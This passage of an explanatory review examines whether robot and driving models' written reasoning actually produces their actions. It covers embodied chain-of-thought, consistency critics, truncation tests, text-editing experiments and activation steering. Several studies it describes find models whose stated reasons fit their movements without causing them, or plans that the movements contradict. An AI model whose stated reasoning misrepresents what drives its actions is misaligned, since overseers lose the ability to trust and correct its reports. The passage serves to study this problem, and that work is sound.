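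It still doesn't locate the fault when the robot has the correct words but reaches for the wrong object. To find it, a researcher could put a red cup and a blue cup on the table and run the robot twice from the same starting noise, asking for a different cup each time. If the robot reaches for the red cup both times, the researcher could take activations from a run where it correctly reached for the blue cup and copy them into successive layers of the failed run. This would show where a correction begins to work. Both runs should have the same layout, so that the copied activations don't also carry information about a different location.

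### A higher success rate as evidence

Some methods use a model's activations to improve its performance. Grant and colleagues describe one, COAST (2026), which moves the activations of one layer towards a subspace found in successful attempts. It raised success on the requested tasks in π0.5, π0-FAST and GR00T N1.5.

COAST uses conceptors, matrices that keep the directions in which a set of activations varies strongly and weaken the rest. In the standard form, if $R$ is the correlation matrix of the activations and $\beta$ sets how much the conceptor lets through, the conceptor is

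$$C = R\,(R + \beta^{-2} I)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\beta = 1$, a direction with a strength of 9 in $R$ keeps 9/10 of its size, and one with a strength of 0.1 keeps about 1/11. A conceptor made from successful attempts therefore favours whatever those attempts have in common.

The gain shows that the activations contain information that can help the robot, but not that the subspace represents success or that its absence caused the original failures. Successful attempts may share a steady arm, a familiar layout or fewer unusual activations, and steering towards any of these could help. Success also rose when Park and colleagues steered a robot model away from an impaired version of itself, although their method didn't identify why any particular attempt had failed.

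An explanation of a robot's failures gains more support if it correctly predicts which ones an intervention will remove. Suppose a researcher believes that a robot picks up the wrong cup because its action expert receives too little information about the instruction. Strengthening that information should reduce wrong choices when there are two cups on the table, but have little effect when there is only one, or on how often the robot drops a cup. If all three results improve equally, the intervention has probably made the robot more reliable in general.

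## The view that a model should state its reasons, and whether those reasons produce its actions

Several VLAs now describe the scene, plan the task and name the next movement in text before they generate an action. Researchers call this embodied chain-of-thought reasoning. If a robot keeps picking up the wrong cup, researchers who study its features need access to the model's weights and a way to test each feature's label. A model that writes "pick up the blue cup" before the robot moves seems to make much of this work unnecessary.

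The main advantage of stated reasons is that anyone can read them, including a robot's owner who has no access to the model's weights. They also come with the action they concern, so a person may notice a mistake before the robot's arm finishes moving. They can include things that a heat map can't show, such as that the robot has already grasped the cup and must now lift it. But stated reasons explain the movement only if they helped produce it.

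### From instruction to movement

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained OpenVLA's network to write before it acts. Recorded demonstrations contain images, an instruction and movements, but no reasons, so the researchers used other programs to add them:

1. A vision-language model describes the scene, and a detector marks the objects in the picture.
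2. A program works out which way the gripper moves over the next four time steps and selects one of 729 set phrases, such as "move left".
3. Other programs find the gripper's position in the picture.
4. Gemini 1.0, a language model, receives the instruction, the scene description and the movement phrases. It writes a plan, picks the current sub-task at each moment and briefly explains each choice.

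The network then learned to predict this text, followed by the usual seven action tokens. For example, when the task was to put a carrot in a red bowl, one version of the model wrote a four-step plan: move to the carrot, grasp it, move to the bowl and release it. It then wrote that the robot had grasped the carrot and should move to the bowl, which was to the right, so the robot should "move right". The action tokens turn this phrase into an exact movement. The model then receives a new camera image and writes again.

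The researchers gave Gemini the direction of each movement before it wrote the explanations used as training text. If a person had moved right to avoid a glass, Gemini might have written that the bowl was on the right. The robot model therefore learns to write reasons that fit the movements, which may not be the reasons the demonstrators had.

Writing out reasons also takes time, because the model generates about 350 tokens per step instead of seven. In *Fast ECoT*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured a delay of about five seconds per step on one graphics card. *ThinkingVLA* (2026), which mixes text with images in its reasoning, describes the delay as a drawback of all models that reason before acting.

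### Functionality, agreement and faithfulness

Suppose a driving model writes "change lanes because a fallen tree blocks the road", and the car changes lanes. People might praise this text for any of three properties:

- Functionality means that writing the text makes the model drive better.
- Agreement means that the movement matches the text, as it does here.
- Faithfulness means that the text describes what produced the movement. Without the tree, the car should stay in its lane.

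Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, introduce the terms functionality and faithfulness for robot models. They argue that a faithful model's stated reasons must agree with its actions, but that agreement alone is not enough, because a model could choose a lane change directly from the image and write a matching reason alongside it.

There is good evidence that a model's written reasons help produce its actions. Zawalski and colleagues ran 314 trials per model on a physical robot arm. From a familiar camera viewpoint, success rose from 44% for OpenVLA to 66% for a version that writes out its reasons, and from an unfamiliar viewpoint it rose from 30% to 64%. A version that wrote only about sub-tasks reached 48% from both viewpoints, so much of the gain came from text about positions and movements. But learning to write where objects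 are could improve the network's use of the image even if the action tokens didn't depend on the finished text.

Some developers have also improved performance without readable text. In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue that language is too coarse for controlling a robot, since a single sub-task can last for many action chunks. Their model passes lists of numbers to its action generator without turning them into words. Its average success rate on the LIBERO-PRO benchmark was 64.0%, compared with 58.0% for π0.5. If this approach proves better, developers will have to choose between performance and a readable account of the model's reasoning.

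### Checking whether the text and the movement fit

In a model that writes before it acts, the text $z$ depends on the observation $o$, and the action $a$ depends on both:

$$\pi(a,z\mid o) = \pi(z\mid o)\,\pi(a\mid z,o)$$

Because $o$ also appears in the last term, information from the camera can reach the action without passing through the text. Foutter and colleagues describe an ideal model that closes this route. It writes a scene description $z_1$, a justification $z_2$ and a manoeuvre $z_3$, and each part depends only on the one before:

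$$\pi(a,z\mid o) = p(z_1\mid o)\,p(z_2\mid z_1)\,p(z_3\mid z_2)\,p(a\mid z_3)$$

If someone replaced "keep lane" with "turn right" in such a model, the car would have to turn right. But the words "turn right" don't describe the curve of the road, so a practical model also needs the image to generate the path. Even a faithful text can therefore explain only part of the movement.

A direct test of faithfulness changes the text and observes the action. Foutter and colleagues consider this impractical as a training method, so they check consistency instead. For each output, a judge decides whether the description fits the scene, the justification fits the description, the manoeuvre fits the justification, and the path fits both the manoeuvre and the justification. An output passes only if all five pairs fit. They acknowledge that a model could pass every check and still compute its path without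 using the text.

Before training their own model, the researchers compared two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model from NVIDIA, on 200 examples. One version had extra training with reinforcement learning. A person judged whether each version's text matched the scene. The extra training often brought the model's path closer to the recorded one, even when the text was no better or was worse.

They then trained a critic called Pinocchio to recognise inconsistent pairs, using labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's labels matched the majority view of four human judges in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the kind of pair. They used Pinocchio's scores as a reward when training a driving model, which they tested on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

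| Training | Outputs that passed all five checks | Path error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.7% | 6.117 |
| Reward for an accurate path only | 43.4% | 4.169 |
| Reward for text that matches an expert's reasoning | 57.5% | 4.282 |
| Reward from Pinocchio | 61.4% | 4.324 |

Compared with training for accuracy alone, Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 percentage points and path error by about 4%. But Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and judged the final outputs, so some of the consistency gain may come from learning to match Gemini's judgments.

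In a second test, Gemini added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio produced a suitable path in 21 scenes (31.8%) and suitable text in 12 (18.2%). It connected the two correctly in about five scenes (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5, which is too few to show that either model is better. In at least nine scenes, the path suited the hazard but the text did not. Unless those paths would have been the same without the hazard, the model was responding to something in the image that the text did not mention.

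### Cutting the text short

Duan and colleagues tried to measure how much the action depends on the text. They stop the model after the first $i$ of its $N$ reasoning steps, make it predict an action $A_i$ immediately, and compare this with the action $A$ that follows the complete text:

$$AF_i = \lVert A_i - A \rVert_1$$

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two actions. They call it action faithfulness and take a larger distance as a sign that the action depends more on the missing text.

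In this invented example, a robot writes a plan, a sub-task and a direction. Each action is a movement in centimetres to the right, forward and up.

| Text before the action | Action | Distance from the final action |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2.5, 0, −1) | 0.5 |
| Plan | (0, 2, −1) | 3 + 2 + 0 = 5 |
| Plan and sub-task | (2, 0, −1) | 1 |
| Plan, sub-task and direction | (3, 0, −1) | 0 |

The distance of 5 shows that the text after the plan changed the action, but not that the action changed because of what the text said. The network always saw the complete text in training, so a text that stops after the plan is unfamiliar and could disturb the movement by itself. To separate the two effects, a researcher could replace the missing text with irrelevant text of the same length. If the action stayed just as far from the final one, the meaning of the missing text would matter.

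Small distances are also hard to interpret. Half a centimetre may determine whether the robot grasps the carrot, so the distance of 0.5 is only weak evidence that the robot barely needs the text. The same total could come from a change to the gripper command, which may matter much more than a small shift of the arm.

Duan and colleagues found that the distance was notably low when the model wrote no reasoning. They suggest this is because the network started as OpenVLA, which acts without writing out reasoning. If so, the network may still map images directly to actions as it did before the new training, and the text may only correct the result.

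*Fast ECoT* reduces the delay in a way that further weakens the link between stated reasons and actions. It generates the new text and the new action in parallel, and both draw on the text from the previous step. The text that appears alongside an action therefore can't have produced it, and a person reading along would need to know which text each action had used. The fastest version cut the delay from about 5 seconds to 0.7 and still succeeded more often than the original in simulation (77.5% against 70.3%).

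### Movements that don't carry out the plan

*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that write a correct plan and then do something else. In one example, the plan is to pick up the soup, but the robot grasps the cream cheese. On familiar tasks, one of the paper's models always wrote correct plans, and most failures came from the movements.

The training method helps explain how this can happen. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned π0 with equal weight on its text and its actions:

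$$L = \tfrac12\,L_{\text{text}} + \tfrac12\,L_{\text{action}}$$

The action loss rewards the model for reproducing the demonstrator's movement, given the image, the instruction and the plan. In the training data, all three indicate the same movement, so the model can achieve a low loss without using the plan. No term in the loss penalises a movement for contradicting the plan.

To fix this, the researchers generate ten action sequences and simulate the outcome of each. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, compares the final image of each simulation with the plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes. When the researchers changed the background and camera position, this method succeeded 45% of the time, more than 17 percentage points above the next best method.

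The paper describes the problem as a lack of faithfulness, but its method tests whether the movement agrees with the plan. The method also makes the plan a cause of the movement, in an unusual way, because GPT-4o would have selected a different sequence for a different plan. This doesn't show whether π0 used the plan when it generated the ten candidates.

### Changing the text before the robot acts

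Editing the model's text while leaving the image unchanged tests faithfulness more directly. Zawalski and colleagues let a person interrupt the robot once per attempt with advice such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT revised the model's text to reflect the advice, and the robot used the new text for five steps. Success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. OpenVLA improved less when the researchers added similar advice to its instruction.

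This shows that the text can affect the movement, but the advice often contained information the model had missed. Following a person's correction also doesn't show that the model's own text determines its movements when nobody intervenes. Zawalski and colleagues warn that the model could write one plan and follow another, although the two often matched in practice.

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, tested DeepThinkVLA, which writes new text before every chunk of ten actions. On LIBERO's Goal tasks, where the robot needs language to know what to do, replacing the object names in the model's text lowered success from 97.3% to 76.5%, even though the instruction still named the right objects. The researchers looked at five of these attempts, and in the two that failed, the robot acted on the object named in the altered text.

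Trinh and colleagues also gave the robot an instruction that named the wrong object. Success rose from 11.5% when the model wrote its own text from this instruction to 59.3% when they supplied the text it would have written from the correct one, and it rose on all ten tasks. Only the supplied text named the right goal, so this is strong evidence that the text can produce the action. But they had predicted that success would come within 5 to 15 percentage points of normal, and it stayed 38 points below. The wrong instruction may have influenced the action directly, or the conflict between the instruction and the supplied text may have disrupted it.

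The object names seem to matter more than the rest of the text. Replacing them did more damage than the six other kinds of change that Trinh and colleagues tried. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises the same study as finding that the order of steps and the spatial words made little difference to the action. Someone who reads "the bowl is on the left, so move left" may therefore learn which object the robot will go to, but not whether the stated position influenced the action.

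### Correcting mistakes in the text

If the text a model writes produces its actions, correcting mistakes in the text should improve the model's behaviour. Karnik and colleagues tested this on two models without changing their weights. They trained a separate model to estimate, from the camera image and the unfinished text, how likely the finished text was to be correct. When the estimate was low, their program favoured words that raised it.

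For Alpamayo 1.5, this increased the share of correct texts from 75.9% to 90.0%, according to Claude Opus 5. The researchers then let the model drive in 888 simulated scenes. In the 300 where the uncorrected model had strayed furthest from the recorded path, the collision rate fell from 15.33% to 10.67%. In one scene, the model wrote that it should accelerate because the light for going straight was green, although the light for its own turn was yellow. Replacing this with text about stopping made the car slow down.

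The benefit was smaller across all 888 scenes, where the rates correspond to 144 collisions before the correction and 136 after, a difference that could be due to chance. In the 300 difficult scenes, collisions fell from 46 to 32, so in the other 588 they must have risen from 98 to 104. Selecting scenes where the original model did badly can also exaggerate an improvement, because some of those runs might have gone better on a second attempt even without the correction.

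The evidence that the car does what the text says is also weaker than it first appears. After the correction, the model wrote 6,066 statements about braking, up from 2,701, and the total drop in speed after them grew from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second. If these totals cover all the statements, the average drop per statement after the correction was only about 0.004 metres per second. The yellow-signal example is more convincing because only the text changed, but it is a single scene.

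The correction improved DeepThinkVLA's text but not its behaviour. The share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding an object rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the share of correct choices of action rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. But the correction turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures, so the success rate over 1,509 attempts went from 78.86% to 78.26%.

To find out why, Karnik and colleagues replaced the model's text during 100 attempts and left the instruction unchanged.

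| Text given to the robot | Success |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Corrected text | 89% |
| Wrong object names | 87% |
| Reversed actions, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of the differences from the first row was statistically significant, although the test could have missed effects of up to about 10 percentage points. The text had some effect, since the edits changed the gripper command in 19% to 27% of the affected chunks. But reversing the stated action changed the command less often than gibberish did, which suggests that the edits disturbed the movement without directing it.

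### Why the same model gave different results

Trinh and colleagues and Karnik and colleagues seem to contradict each other about DeepThinkVLA, but much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. Trinh and colleagues ran their main test on tasks where language alone determines the goal. In an earlier comparison, wrong object names lowered success by 19.3 percentage points on the Goal tasks but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on the three other groups. Karnik and colleagues measured success across all four groups while varying the lighting, textures and surrounding objects. In many of their scenes, the image and the intact instruction could have been enough for the model to succeed.

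The kind of mistake also matters. DeepThinkVLA named the right object in 94.4% of its texts before any correction, so correcting the names could help little. Most of the improvement was in the grip and the choice of action, and correcting these showed no benefit in the substitution test. A text can therefore be faithful about the robot's target but not about why it closes its gripper.

The difference in tasks may not fully explain the disagreement. In the test with 100 attempts, the statistical range for the effect of wrong object names ran from a drop of 5 points to a gain of 7. The average drop across the four groups in the earlier comparison was about 8 points, outside that range. Running both kinds of edit on the same tasks, with the same version of the model, would show how much of the disagreement remains.

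Being able to read the text a model writes doesn't show that the text affects the model's action. The same is true of an instruction that a probe reads from the activations.

### Written reasons for video and 3D

The experiments on written reasons described above all concern robots and cars. In video generation, Wan's rewritten prompt partly serves as a written reason, because it affects the clip and can explain details such as the Viking's horns. But the language model that writes it can't access the generator's activations, so its text can't explain why the generator put the Viking on the left or made his axe pass through the mammoth.

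If a single network wrote a plan and then generated the video or 3D shape, researchers could use the same tests as for robots. They could keep the starting noise fixed, change "the ball rolls left" to "the ball rolls right" in the plan, and see whether the ball changed direction. They would also need to try irrelevant changes of the same length, because any new wording might alter the clip.

A caption that a separate model writes afterwards is much weaker evidence, because the captioning model has only the finished output. It would write the same caption for a filmed clip with identical pixels, even though no generator produced that clip. Given one of WaLa's broken spheres, it might describe an explosion. It could not infer from the picture that uneven input points had shifted the activations in one layer at the first denoising step.
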